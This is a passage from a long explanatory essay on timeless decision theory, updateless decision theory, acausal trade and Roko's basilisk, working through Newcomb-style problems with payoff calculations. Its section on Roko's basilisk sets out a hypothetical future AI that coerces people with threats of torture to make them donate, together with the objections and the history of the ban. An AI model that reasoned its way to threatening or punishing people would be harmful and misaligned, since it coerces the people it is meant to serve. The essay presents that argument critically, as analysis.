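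At step 3, she sets the output of the same computation that is carrying out these steps. She doesn't need to know that output in advance, because she compares the possible outputs and returns the best one. Any exact copy of her does the same.

In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky extends the arrows in step 1 to every other instantiation and simulation of the agent's computation. A further part of the rule, which Drescher quotes in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010), extends them to other computations that depend on the agent's. If nothing else depends on her computation, TDT and CDT lead to the same choice. For example, an agent choosing between a button that pays $1,000 and one that pays $10,000 presses the second under both theories.

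### Why the agent chews the gum

EDT and TDT give the same numbers in Newcomb's problem but differ in the chewing-gum case, where a gene makes people prone both to throat abscesses and to chewing gum, while the gum itself protects against abscesses. The gene comes before the choice in the diagram. Under TDT, setting the output of the agent's computation changes only what comes after that output, so the probability that she has the gene stays the same. She chews because chewing lowers her risk of death whether or not she has the gene.

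Yudkowsky doubts that the case could arise among people who had thought about it. If they all followed CDT, everyone who had read the research would chew gum, and chewing would no longer be a sign of the gene. He therefore complicates his own treatment and invents a population in which the gene works by changing how people decide. Those without it run a computation *E*, which follows a simple form of EDT and returns "don't chew". Those with it run a different computation *X*, which returns "chew". The gene affects which computation a person runs, but not what either computation returns.

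Louie has the gene. If he asks what would happen if he avoided gum, he has to suppose that *X* returns "don't chew" for everyone who runs it. They would all still have the gene, and their risk would rise from 89% to 99%. Nobody in the population would chew, so avoiding gum would not be a sign of good genes. Someone who avoids gum because it would be good news about his genes is imagining that *X* returns one answer for him and another for everyone else.

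This answers more of Nozick's question about how the two problems differ than the comparison of precommitments did, because it identifies a mechanism. The predictor's forecast depends on the output of the agent's computation, while her genes do not.

The answer depends on the diagram being right, though, and an agent can't work out the direction of the arrows from the statistics alone. Suppose scientists had examined everyone's way of deciding at birth and given the gene to those who would later chew gum. The death rates and the proportion of chewers with the gene could be exactly the same. But the gene would depend on the output of Louie's computation, so under TDT he should avoid gum. To use the theory, an agent needs to know both how strongly her choice is correlated with what she cares about and why.

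Newcomb's Soda works like the ordinary gum case. The flavour of ice cream a person picks is a sign of which soda she drank earlier, but a random procedure assigned the soda independently of how she decides. A timeless agent therefore eats the vanilla and collects the extra $1,000.

### Playing against a copy

Yudkowsky says in the paper's abstract that TDT leads to mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. A longer abstract adds that this holds "under certain circumstances". He doesn't work through an example in the body of the paper, but the circumstances follow from the procedure above.

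Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the agent is certain that the other player is running the same computation as she is, she compares only two cases. She gets 3 if the computation returns "cooperate" and 1 if it returns "defect", so she cooperates.

She will rarely be certain. Let *r* be the probability that the other player is running her computation, and let *c* be the probability that an unrelated player cooperates. Her expected payoffs are:

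- Cooperate: 3*r* + (1 − *r*) × 3*c*
- Defect: *r* + (1 − *r*) × (5*c* + 1 − *c*) = *r* + (1 − *r*)(1 + 4*c*)

Cooperating is better when

2*r* > (1 − *r*)(1 + *c*)

The left-hand side is what she gains by cooperating if the other player is running her computation, since both then get 3 instead of 1. The right-hand side is what she gives up by cooperating against an unrelated player. Defecting would get her 2 more if that player cooperates and 1 more if he defects, for an average of 1 + *c*.

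If unrelated players cooperate half the time, so that *c* = 0.5, she should cooperate when *r* is above 3/7, or about 43%:

| Chance that the other player runs her computation | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 20% | 1.80 | 2.60 |
| 3/7 (about 43%) | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| 80% | 2.70 | 1.40 |
| 100% | 3.00 | 1.00 |

The threshold is one-third if unrelated players always defect. It rises to one-half if they always cooperate, because the agent can exploit players who cooperate whatever she does.

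These are the payoffs, in dollars, of the game that Hofstadter played with twenty friends, six of whom cooperated and got $15 each. Suppose, generously, that all six were running the same computation. They would have done better if it had returned "defect", because all twenty players would then have defected and got $19 each. With everyone else defecting, at least eight people would have had to run the same computation to make cooperation worthwhile.

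It is easy to overestimate *r* by mistaking it for the probability that the two players will choose alike. An unrelated player who cooperates half the time will match the agent's choice half the time by chance. Two sisters might nearly always make the same choice because their parents brought them up to trust people, or not to. If their upbringing affects their choices other than through a shared way of reasoning, it is like the gene in the gum case, and under TDT it gives neither sister a reason to cooperate.

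Two players who both follow TDT may still fail to cooperate, because they may be running the same algorithm on different inputs. If one thinks she is facing a near-copy and the other thinks he is facing a stranger, she cooperates and he defects, which leaves her with nothing.

In a game with real stakes, the other player also has a motive to seem like-minded, since someone who persuades the agent of it and then defects gets 5. If the owners of two copies of a program have compared the code line by line, they can be confident that *r* is high, provided that both copies also receive the same information. Most people who feel that they think alike have no comparable evidence. The agent has to establish how similar the other player is before the argument for cooperation applies, and TDT does not do this for her.

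### Predictors that only approximate

Andy's copy was exact, but a predictor might forecast a choice without running the whole computation. Yudkowsky compares this to the story in which a teacher told the young Gauss to add the numbers from 1 to 100 and he saw at once that the answer was 5,050. A predictor could also leave out details that make no difference. It might simulate Andy in a million rooms with walls of various colours, find that 99.9% of the simulated Andys take only box B, and forecast with the same confidence that the real Andy will do so in a room of another colour.

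If the shortcut provably gives the same answer as Andy's computation, one node can represent both. If it usually but not always gives the same answer, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from Andy's computation to the forecast and attaches an error rate. He points the arrow this way because changing how Andy decides would change the forecast, but not the other way around. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the calculation is then the same as under EDT.

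Yudkowsky calls this reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc". He thinks the underlying problem is that causal diagrams are meant for physical processes and poorly suited to mathematical facts that imply one another. In a causal chain from *A* to *B* to *C*, an observer who knows *A* may still learn something about *C* by looking at *B*. But if *A* logically implies *B* and *B* implies *C*, an observer who knows *A* can already deduce *C*, and *B* adds nothing. He considers freeing decision theory from causal diagrams too large a task for the paper, and says his solution would have to be abandoned if it led an agent to take seriously a world that she could tell was impossible or very unlikely.

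A predictor's track record also doesn't show where the arrow belongs in the causal diagram. A predictor might be right 99% of the time by modeling how people reason, or by looking up a trait, such as a gene, that correlates with two-boxing. TDT recommends taking one box in the first case and both boxes in the second.

An agent who can't tell which she faces can do a calculation like the one for the prisoner's dilemma. Let *s* be the probability that the forecast comes from her own computation, and suppose that otherwise the forecast is unrelated to the computation's result. Taking only box B gains her an expected *s* × $1,000,000 and costs her $1,000, so she should do it whenever *s* is above one in a thousand. She therefore hardly needs to know how the predictor works, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma above she needs a probability of between a third and a half. The usual version of Newcomb's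 problem makes TDT look much easier to apply than it is in games where the stakes are closer together.

Yudkowsky argues that CDT gives the wrong expected utilities even if other people's treatment of an agent depends only very slightly on what she is disposed to do, for example because she blushes faintly when she lies. In Newcomb's problem, a dependence of 0.0001, the figure he gives as an example, would add $100 to the value of one-boxing. That is too little to justify giving up $1,000, so the flaw he finds in CDT does not always change what an agent should do.

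### What the paper leaves undone

In the paper's section "The Timeless Decision Procedure", Yudkowsky gives the central idea in a sentence but postpones the formal algorithm, because he wants to add steps related to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's idea of ratifiability. An act is ratifiable if the agent would still prefer it after deciding on it. Yudkowsky plans to justify the extra steps by working through a problem that requires them, but the paper ends before he does so.

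He also doesn't say how an agent should assign probabilities to the results of computations she hasn't carried out. He writes that "ask a human mathematician" will do for now. This is adequate for choosing between two possible answers to a multiplication problem, but less helpful for estimating how likely a stranger is to reach the same decision as the agent.

"Timeless Decision Theory" introduces two puzzles in its opening pages and never returns to them. The first, which Yudkowsky takes from Matt Weiner, is about a person whose friend has fallen down a mineshaft. Some people are secretly robots, with rockets in their heels that fire only during a rescue. All robots decide to jump in after a friend and almost no humans do, but the person at the edge doesn't know whether she is a robot. The procedure seems to give the same answer as in the gum case. Jumping doesn't make her a robot, so she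 should jump only if the chance that she already is one justifies the risk. In the second puzzle, from Nick Bostrom, the agent doesn't know whether the predictor fills box B before or after she chooses. A second predictor, which has never been wrong, tells her that either she will take both boxes and the first predictor will act after she chooses, or she will take only one and the first predictor has already acted. It is less obvious how to draw the arrows for this puzzle.

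The most serious gap is in the first step. The paper gives no general method for finding which other things in the world depend on the output of the agent's computation, and a programmer could not write a timeless agent without one. An agent who already has the right diagram can do the rest with simple arithmetic. Dai's UDT, described in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, started instead from an algorithm that has access to its own source code and all its data and must choose what to output.

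### Worlds that could not have happened

Given a particular problem, Andy's computation has only one possible output, just as 678 × 987 has only one answer, 669,186. If the computation's output is "take only box B", then Andy supposes something logically impossible when he considers what would happen if it were "take both". This is like asking what would follow if 678 × 987 were 669,168. Statements about what would follow from a logical impossibility are called logical counterfactuals. Andy relies on one for every option he does not choose, and Yudkowsky traced nearly all the confusion about Newcomb's problem to them.

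Yudkowsky also tried to dispel the feeling that a choice can't matter if the facts are already fixed. In a version of the problem by the science writer Martin Gardner, box B is transparent and holds a piece of paper with a large number on it. The agent wins the million if the number is prime, but she can't tell whether it is. The predictor chose a prime only if it expected her to take just that box. Gardner said that nobody can make a number prime by an act of will. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that nobody can change her own decision either, since it only ever has one value. He proposed dropping the word "change" and saying that her decision *determines* what is in the box. A person's choices are part of the physical world, so they can be part of what fixes the future.

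This is a good reply to someone who thinks determinism makes deliberation pointless. It works less well against a causal decision theorist, who can accept that the decision determines the box's contents in this sense but deny that this kind of determination should guide choice.

Settling that disagreement would require knowing what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently, which Yudkowsky concedes nobody can observe. He calls EDT and CDT "eternally unfalsifiable", and says the same of TDT. Any experiment that one side proposes will be one that its own theory passes. An evidential theorist looks at other people who made the other choice. A timeless theorist tells the causal agent to take one box just once and see what she finds. A causal theorist wants some outside force, unknown to the predictor, to press the one-box button for the agent, and correctly expects that the box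 would then be empty.

Yudkowsky nevertheless gives four arguments for imagining the alternatives in TDT's way.

He argues that a timeless agent's predictions stay accurate even if she tries a different action out of curiosity. If she takes both boxes one day, the predictor will have foreseen it and she will find $1,000, as she expected. A causal agent may do worse. Suppose box B was full in 63 of the last 100 games, and a third button takes both boxes and also places a $100 bet that box B is full, which returns $500 if it wins. A causal agent who puts the chance at 63% expects to gain $215 from the bet. But if she presses the button, the predictor will have foreseen it and left box B empty, and she will lose her $100.

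The causal agent can avoid this by recognizing that she is the sort of person who takes both boxes, so box B is likely to be empty. Yudkowsky replies that she will then have to revise her predictions if she ever decides to take one box. That is true, but it doesn't show that her counterfactuals are wrong. When the timeless agent takes both boxes out of curiosity, the predictor has foreseen that too, so she learns what happens to people who were correctly predicted to take both. The causal agent wanted to know what would happen if her choice changed but the prediction did not. The argument works better against EDT. If someone without the gene avoids gum because she expects chewers to do badly, a few months of chewing would show her that her risk had gone down.

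His second argument is that a causal agent imagines worlds that she can see are contradictory. She knows that Andy and his copy run the same computation, yet she supposes that one takes a single box while the other takes both. A timeless agent also imagines impossible worlds, but she doesn't know which ones are impossible until she has decided. This difference is real if the causal agent supposes that one computation has two outputs, but she doesn't have to. She can imagine that the computation returns "take both" in each place and that a stray particle then makes Andy's hand move to the one-box button. That world isn't contradictory, and it is close to what Pearl's "do" represents. The timeless agent also loses her advantage if she knows what she will decide. An agent that can prove facts about its own program may know this, and later researchers who tried to define logical counterfactuals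 had to deal with such agents.

The third argument is that a timeless agent describes herself with the same diagram she would use for anyone else in her position. This is a good objection to Bob, who predicts a thousand other players correctly and then adopts a worse model for himself. But the argument supports the diagrams more than it supports the decision rule, because a causal agent could keep the full diagram, including the node for the shared computation, and cut the links into her act when she chooses. Yudkowsky allows for this when he says that people can accept the diagrams without accepting TDT.

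Finally, he argues that agents who imagine the alternatives in this way win on Newcomb-like problems. They do end up with more money if the diagram is accurate and the predictor responds only to what people decide. But winning on these problems was the reason for wanting a new theory, so it adds no independent support. It also won't persuade a two-boxer such as Joyce's Rachel, who already agrees that one-boxers end up richer.

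## Acausal trade, threats and Roko's basilisk, from 2010

Under TDT, Andy takes his copy into account because he knows it runs the same computation. By 2010 rationalists were applying similar reasoning to agents who would never meet, such as a person and a machine that nobody had built yet. They call this kind of cooperation *acausal trade*. The LessWrong wiki article *Acausal trade* defines it as two agents each benefiting by predicting what the other wants and doing it, even though they may be unable to communicate or affect each other and may have no direct evidence that the other exists.

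### Trading with someone you will never meet

The article gives the example of two programs, one that values time most as a resource and one that values space most. Either may end up running somewhere rich in the resource the other values most, where it can do little for itself but a lot for the other.

Suppose, for example, that each program is equally likely to land in either kind of place, where it can produce 10 units of value for the program that prefers the local resource or 1 unit for the other. If both work only for themselves, each expects 5.5 units. If both work for whichever program prefers the local resource, each expects 10. But if one works only for itself while the other cooperates, the first expects 10.5 and the second only 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the players can't sign a contract or punish cheating.

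Acausal trade can solve it only under these conditions:

1. Each agent can model the other well enough. It must think it likely enough that such an agent exists, and then predict what that agent will do. LessWrong lists several ways to do this: an agent might know the other's source code, know that the other's mind works like its own, or be able to simulate or analyse the other's behaviour.
2. Each agent's choice depends on that modelling. If the space program would help whatever it predicted about its partner, the time program could take the help and give nothing back.
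3. Both agents gain. Each must want something the other can provide, so a very weak agent may have nothing worth offering to a very powerful one.

People often object that an agent could back out at the last moment, after the other had committed itself. The usual answer is that a good enough predictor would have foreseen this and not helped. That answer depends on how accurate the prediction is. In the example above, backing out gains the agent half a unit, so it has no reason to be sincere if its partner can't distinguish a sincere program from one that will back out.

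Computer programs can meet these conditions. LaVictoire and colleagues (2014) studied a prisoner's dilemma played once between programs that can read each other's source code. They found a natural class of programs that cooperate without prior coordination, whereas earlier researchers had produced cooperation only between identical or nearly identical programs. The researcher Caspar Oesterheld has worked on programs that simulate each other, which he discusses in the AXRP podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026). Two programs that only simulated each other would never finish. One solution is for each to cooperate outright a small fraction of the time and otherwise base its move on what the simulated opponent does. So the players don't have to be copies, but each needs access to the other's code, and nobody has the source code of a distant civilisation or a future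 AI.

### Cooperation across a large universe

Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) argues for a kind of cooperation that doesn't require access to anyone's code. It begins with a variant of Hofstadter's game in which twenty people who reason alike each choose between adding $2 to everyone else's winnings and adding $5 to their own. Each gets $38 if they all cooperate and $5 if they all defect.

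Oesterheld thinks that players who are similar enough should cooperate, but that this seldom matters on Earth because people usually have better evidence about what others will do than their own choices. In one of his examples, a postal worker with an excellent record of predicting the replies tells a player that 18 of the other 19 will defect. The player can then learn almost nothing more about the others' choices from her own, so she loses her reason to cooperate.

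We cannot find out what distant civilisations have decided, but if the universe is large enough, some of their members will be thinking about the same problem in much the same way as we are. Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. She can do 1 more unit of good by her own standards, or 100 units for agents elsewhere who value art, science and flourishing societies. One of those agents mainly values art and lives in a world with plenty of it, but also with a great deal of suffering that the agent could easily relieve. If the two reason alike, each is more likely to be generous if the other is, and both do better when they are generous.

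An agent can't exempt itself from this. Oesterheld's character Dennis would like the rational policy to be "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". But everyone else has the same reasons to want an exception for themselves, so if he defects for those reasons, he should expect the others to defect too.

Most agents may never think about any of this. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99% of them have no correlation with us, and that our cooperating raises the chance that each of the others cooperates by one percentage point. If those others number a billion, we can expect 10 million more of them to cooperate. He chose these figures to illustrate the argument, and nobody has measured them.

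The share of the extra help that goes to things we value also matters. For two agents, Oesterheld shows that helping is worthwhile if the benefit to the other is greater than the helper's loss divided by *d*, where *d* is how much one agent's cooperation raises the probability that the other cooperates. If each has an 80% chance of matching the other, *d* is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the benefit must be more than 5/3 of the loss. If *d* is 0.01, the benefit must be more than a hundred times the loss.

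The argument needs widely shared values as well as a large universe. If a billion agents all have different values and each helps one other at random, their number doesn't lower the threshold, because the help is spread among a billion candidates. The threshold falls if many agents share the same values. Suppose there are a thousand equally common sets of values. Of the 10 million extra cooperators, about 10,000 will help our values, and about 10,000 who share our values will help someone else's. Our own sacrifice adds only one to the 10,000 made by others who share our values, so cooperation is worthwhile if the benefit exceeds the sacrifice by just 0.01%.

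Oesterheld names five things that must be true of anyone who takes part:

- They care about the state of the world, and not only about their own actions or feelings.
- They care about what happens in distant parts of the universe.
- Others can work out what they value.
- They have some power to help others.
- Everyone gains if they all cooperate.

The third may be the hardest to satisfy. Oesterheld hopes to learn about alien values from biological and cultural evolution, but claims only that we can get at least weak evidence about them.

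None of this depends on TDT in particular. Oesterheld notes that EDT and UDT also support this sort of cooperation, and *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) adds TDT's successor FDT and some variants of CDT. Standard CDT does not support it. A causal agent who rewrote herself wouldn't come to support it either, because distant agents are not copies of her new program. TDT is stricter than EDT here because it requires the 1% to come from a shared way of deciding, not just similar temperaments.

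Oesterheld recommends promoting ordinary cooperation and moral pluralism, and making sure that future superintelligent AIs reason correctly about decision theory. But an agent that can keep a promise to someone it will never meet may also be able to carry out a threat against that person, and rationalists had been worrying about this since 2010.

### Roko's argument

According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, a hostile but detailed account, Stuart Armstrong introduced "acausal blackmail" on LessWrong in March 2010 as an implication of TDT. On July 23 a user called Roko, then an intern at the Singularity Institute, posted *Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick*. Its central argument later became known as Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because just knowing about the threat would supposedly put a person in danger.

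LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* explains the reasoning with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice lives before Bob but knows his source code and is certain that he will exist. Bob will do things she likes if she leaves him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she doesn't. If Bob followed CDT, Alice could see from his code that he wouldn't bother to punish her for a choice she had already made. But if he follows TDT or UDT, he can treat her accurate model of him as another place where his computation runs. His decision then helps determine what she expects, and so whether she leaves him the money.

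Roko put a future AI in Bob's place. His argument can be set out as follows:

1. People will build a superintelligent AI that acts on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), which is roughly what we would want if we knew more and thought more clearly.
2. This AI will prevent disasters that could wipe out humanity, so by its own values it would have been better if people had built it sooner.
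3. Some people who live before it exists know about these dangers and could give more money towards preventing them.
4. These people can predict how the AI will treat them, and they will give more if they expect it to punish them for giving too little.
5. The AI uses a theory such as TDT, so it counts their predictions, and the donations that follow, among the things its choice determines.
6. The AI reasons like a utilitarian and will make some people suffer if that prevents greater suffering.
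7. It will therefore punish people who knew about the dangers and did not give all their disposable income.

Roko thought the AI would be especially likely to target people who had considered this argument, because they would be better able to model the AI. RationalWiki's account adds that the AI might punish a simulation of someone who had died. That would frighten only people who believe a simulation of them would be them.

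Roko was arguing against building an AI of this kind, not trying to raise money for it, as Rob Bensinger points out in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015). Many retellings get this backwards. Roko wanted to replace CEV with something that could not use threats against people who were trying to reduce the risks. He also offered worried donors a way out: they could firmly commit to donating any lottery winnings, then buy a ticket. He reasoned that, on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, some version of the donor would win and pay.

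### Why the threat fails

Most people's first objection is that the AI would gain nothing by punishing anyone. By the time it could do so, donors would already have given whatever they were going to give, and torturing them would waste resources. This objection is enough if the AI follows CDT, but not if it follows TDT, because the same reasoning would stop a rescued hitchhiker from paying her driver. Yudkowsky accepted this in a 2014 Reddit comment, which LessWrong reproduces, writing that most theories that permit cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma also challenge this objection.

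An AI using a logical decision theory would have to consider how much its policy changes what people do. Let *q* be the probability that someone donates if the AI really would punish her for refusing, minus the probability that she donates if it would not. The AI gains *q* times the value of her donation from the threat, but uses resources to punish her if she refuses. If *q* is zero, the AI has no reason to carry out the threat.

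For people in 2010, *q* was zero or extremely close to it, because they could imagine an AI that punished people but couldn't work out what a real one would decide. A timeless decision diagram would have no arrow from the AI's decision to their idea of it. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to become a target for this blackmail even on purpose. An AI would prefer people to believe the threat without having to carry it out, and nobody in 2010 could tell a sincere AI from a bluffing one. This reply comes from within the logical decision theories, since it applies the same condition that limits cooperation under TDT. It would be weaker against an AI whose code people could read. Anyone who hopes to bargain with a real superintelligence also faces the question of whether they can predict its decision.

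A person can also make *q* zero by refusing to donate no matter what the AI would do. If the AI can predict this, it has no reason to threaten her. Yudkowsky gave this answer in 2010, writing that people should engage in all beneficial acausal trades and ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail. This reply also follows the reasoning of the logical decision theories. Yudkowsky and Soares later used it in the FDT paper, where their agent refuses a blackmailer even after receiving his letter.

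A causal agent can't rely on the same reasoning. If she believes that the AI will punish her unless she donates, she donates because doing so will cause her to escape punishment. The system in Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail case is willing to pay for a similar reason. A victim therefore doesn't need a theory like TDT to give in, although the AI needs one to have a reason to punish anyone. David Auerbach had this largely backwards when he wrote in *Slate* in 2014 that the basilisk was dangerous only to people who accepted such theories.

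The policy of ignoring threats is also useful in many other cases. People known never to pay blackmailers are less likely to receive demands, just as people known to keep their promises are more likely to find trading partners. But if a blackmailer wrongly expects someone to pay, or enjoys carrying out threats, the person who refuses will suffer harm that paying would have prevented.

It can also be hard to tell a threat from a tough offer. Suppose two people are dividing $10, and one demands $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing otherwise. Yudkowsky, who thinks $5 would be fair, says that if he faced this demand he would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The person making the demand would then expect slightly less than $5, so she would gain nothing by asking for more than that, and the two would still usually reach a deal. This requires him to have some idea of what is fair,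 and she may disagree with it. LessWrong's page on the basilisk acknowledges that nobody has formally defined an equilibrium without blackmail, or shown which logical decision theories would achieve one.

Another objection, which requires no decision theory, is that one can just as easily imagine an AI that punishes everyone who helped to build it, or one that punishes people for giving in to threats. Pascal's wager faces a similar objection. Pascal argued that people should bet on God because the possible reward is infinite, and critics reply that some other god might punish anyone who believes for that reason. A commenter on Bensinger's post proposed a series of rival AIs that compete for supporters, ending with one that offers rewards and makes no threats. Roko endorsed the comparison with Pascal in 2020. Opposite threats cancel out exactly only if they are equally likely and equally bad,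 and an AI that wants to have existed sooner may be more likely than one that wishes it had never existed. But nobody has a credible way to estimate these probabilities, and Roko's version also depends on many other assumptions.

Yudkowsky also rejected the sixth premise, because threats and torture conflict with the human values that the AI was meant to act on. He said that if he had expected a design to torture people, he would have built a different AI. Roko had drawn nearly the same practical conclusion.

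### The ban

Yudkowsky replied to Roko's post by calling him an idiot and writing, partly in capital letters, that thinking in enough detail about blackmail by superintelligences was the only thing that could give them a motive to carry out the blackmail. According to RationalWiki, he deleted the post and the discussion within four hours and left a notice saying that it had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He banned the subject from LessWrong, and the ban lasted until October 2015.

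Roko left the site and deleted his posts. He later wrote that he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas. Another user protested against the ban by threatening to make a global catastrophe very slightly more likely each time the moderators censored a post, but Yudkowsky did not give in.

Yudkowsky later said on Reddit that he had never thought Roko's version was right. He had been afraid that some variant might work, and he saw no benefit to anyone in reading about it. Bensinger reports that Yudkowsky also wanted to spare other people nightmares and was outraged that Roko had published something Roko himself believed to be dangerous.

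The 2010 comment only partly supports this explanation. Yudkowsky did doubt that anyone foolish enough to try to make the threat work knew enough to succeed. But he also wrote that Roko had potentially given superintelligences a greater motive to do "extremely evil things", and he didn't say that this applied only to other versions of the argument. He later admitted that he should have made this clear. Readers had good reason to conclude that he took the danger seriously, but that doesn't mean he or the other users accepted Roko's argument, which commenters had rejected at the time.

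The ban spread the story further. It also removed the objections along with the argument, so for several years people frightened by the basilisk had trouble finding out on LessWrong why they shouldn't be.

### How many people were frightened?

The basilisk distressed at least a few people. Roko reported that one person at the Singularity Institute had suffered terrible nightmares, and RationalWiki's editors say that worried LessWrong readers emailed them for help. Neither report shows how common this was. The writer Gwern Branwen, a LessWrong user, thought that only a few members took the basilisk very seriously.

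The best available figures, which RationalWiki reproduces, come from a 2016 survey of current and former LessWrong users. In it, 1,606 people answered a question about whether they had ever felt "any sort of anxiety" about the basilisk. Of these, 1,275 (79.4%) said they had not, 142 (8.8%) said they had, and 189 (11.8%) said they had but attributed it to a habit of worrying about everything.

The respondents chose to take part, so they may not be typical, and people who had left the community in distress may have been less likely to answer. The question also doesn't distinguish a moment's unease from lasting fear, or show whether respondents believed the argument. The survey is evidence that terror was not universal in the community and that the reports of distress were not all invented.

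### The basilisk in 2026

The story has long since spread beyond the forum. In 2018 Elon Musk was about to make a joke connecting the basilisk with the rococo style when he found that the singer Grimes had already made it. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* used the episode to introduce readers to the comparison between the basilisk and Pascal's wager. The anthropologist Beth Singler examined the basilisk as an example of "implicit religion" in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*.

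Retellings in 2026 often leave out the objections. The Croatian news site 24sata, in *Uznemirujući misaoni eksperiment oko AI-ja* ("A disturbing thought experiment about AI"), said in July that the threat was real because it was logically inescapable. Roko's argument doesn't support that claim, even assuming the AI would use TDT.

Other writers use the basilisk to discredit warnings about AI. West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026) quotes the commentator Carl Brown, who calls the basilisk a "belief" and connects it with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's book about the danger of superintelligent AI. Brown acknowledges that some people who fear AI reject every version of the basilisk. But he quotes LessWrong's page on Yudkowsky's ban and leaves out the preceding paragraph, which says LessWrong users broadly rejected the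 argument. The blogger declines to examine why a future AI would punish people for things it can no longer change, the step TDT was supposed to supply.

In September 2026, Defector brought up the basilisk in an article responding to two Anthropic employees, one of whom had resigned, who had warned that AI might kill everyone. The article presents helping to build the AI as the lesson of the thought experiment, and says that the experiment's "basic trick" is to make people forget that they can refuse to build dangerous technology. But Roko himself concluded that people should refuse to build this kind of AI. The article also makes a more serious complaint, that people warn of extinction and go on building AI anyway, but this doesn't depend on the basilisk. The employees' warning doesn't depend on it either, because an AI could kill people without ever having threatened them.

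## What replaced it: updateless and functional decision theory, 2009 to 2017

When Roko posted his argument in July 2010, the people developing TDT had known for a year that it failed on a simpler problem involving a coin toss and $100. Wei Dai had already proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), which solves that problem. In 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares published another theory, functional decision theory (FDT), and the two have since replaced TDT.

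### A coin that has already landed

In *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009), Omega, the perfectly honest predictor, tells an agent that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks her for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, provided it predicted that she would pay the $100 on tails. She will never meet Omega again, and she had not heard of the game until now.

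If she refuses, she keeps her $100 and nothing bad happens. But before the toss, being someone who would pay was worth a lot more than being someone who would refuse:

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

Someone who heard of the game in time would want to commit herself to paying, perhaps by signing a contract to forfeit $1,000 if she refused. Nesov removes that option by having her find out too late. He also makes the coin land the same way in nearly all branches of many-worlds quantum mechanics, so she can't tell herself that other versions of her are collecting the $10,000.

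Causal and evidential agents both refuse to pay. The causal agent refuses because the only effect of paying would be to lose $100. The evidential agent already knows that the coin landed tails, so learning that she had paid would only be bad news.

An agent who follows TDT also refuses, because she fills in her diagram with what she knows, including the result of the toss, before she considers each possible output of her computation. The coin doesn't depend on her computation, so it stays at tails whichever output she considers, and paying just costs her $100. The heads case, where her willingness to pay would have earned her $10,000, now has a probability of zero and adds nothing to her expected payoff.

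The hitchhiker at the cash machine has also learned something, namely that the driver rescued her. But the rescue depended on the driver's forecast, which depended on her computation. If she supposes that her computation returns "refuse", then TDT's causal diagram implies that the driver would have left her in the desert. Yudkowsky could therefore claim in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* that TDT solves the hitchhiker problem, while allowing that Nesov and Dai might have solved a problem that TDT did not.

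This reading requires the agent not to hold an observation fixed if it depends on her output. If she held "I am in town" fixed, she would keep her money. Yudkowsky never published the full algorithm, which would have had to specify whether she holds such observations fixed. LessWrong's *Counterfactual mugging* calls TDT's answer to the coin problem "undefined", although most writers think a TDT agent would refuse to pay.

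Refusing to pay is a mistake by Yudkowsky's standard of reflective consistency, because an agent that expected to play many such games would rewrite itself to pay. In July 2009 he included the case, with stakes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, in a list of problems he couldn't solve, and said he had no general theory on which the agent pays.

Many people find it absurd to pay Omega. A commenter on Nesov's post tried to make paying seem natural with a lottery story. A company is selling its last two tickets for $100 each, and one of them will win $10,000. You are away, so your friend buys one for you, and it loses. Most people would feel that they owed him $100, but they would also have a friendship to protect, which is not true of someone deciding whether to pay Omega.

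The case for paying is stronger in a symmetric version of the game, where Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays out $10,000 if the agent would have paid had it landed the other way. An agent who takes the other result into account is certain to end up $9,900 richer, while one who ignores it gets nothing. But nobody has to accept a loss in this version, so a person could pay here and still refuse in Nesov's game, where the coin has gone against her.

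### Choosing without updating

Dai's solution was for the agent to keep considering the possibilities that its observations rule out. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the agent is a program, and it regards the world as a larger program, or a range of possible ones, that runs it as a subroutine. Its present input is all its memories and observations. For each output it could return on that input, the agent works out how all these world programs would run. It then returns the output with the highest expected utility, using the probabilities it started with.

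Dai wrote out the coin game as a short program in which the agent begins with $100. With the coin labelled as in Nesov's version, the agent's final balance is as follows:

| | Coin lands tails | Coin lands heads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays when asked | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuses when asked | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The agent learns from its input that the coin landed tails. It still counts the heads column, because in that column Omega predicts what the agent does when it receives this same input. Omega doesn't need to be infallible. With these stakes, the agent should pay if doing so makes Omega more than one percentage point more likely to predict payment.

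Such an agent still uses evidence. In Dai's second example, someone draws balls one at a time, without replacement, from an urn with five red and five white balls. The agent must give the probability that the next ball is red. After one red ball, four of the remaining nine are red, so the best answer is 4/9. The agent finds it by working out which answer would score best across all the orders of drawing that start with a red ball. A Bayesian who revised her probabilities after each ball would give the same answer. The two choose differently only when what happens in a world they know to be unreal depends on what they do in the real one.

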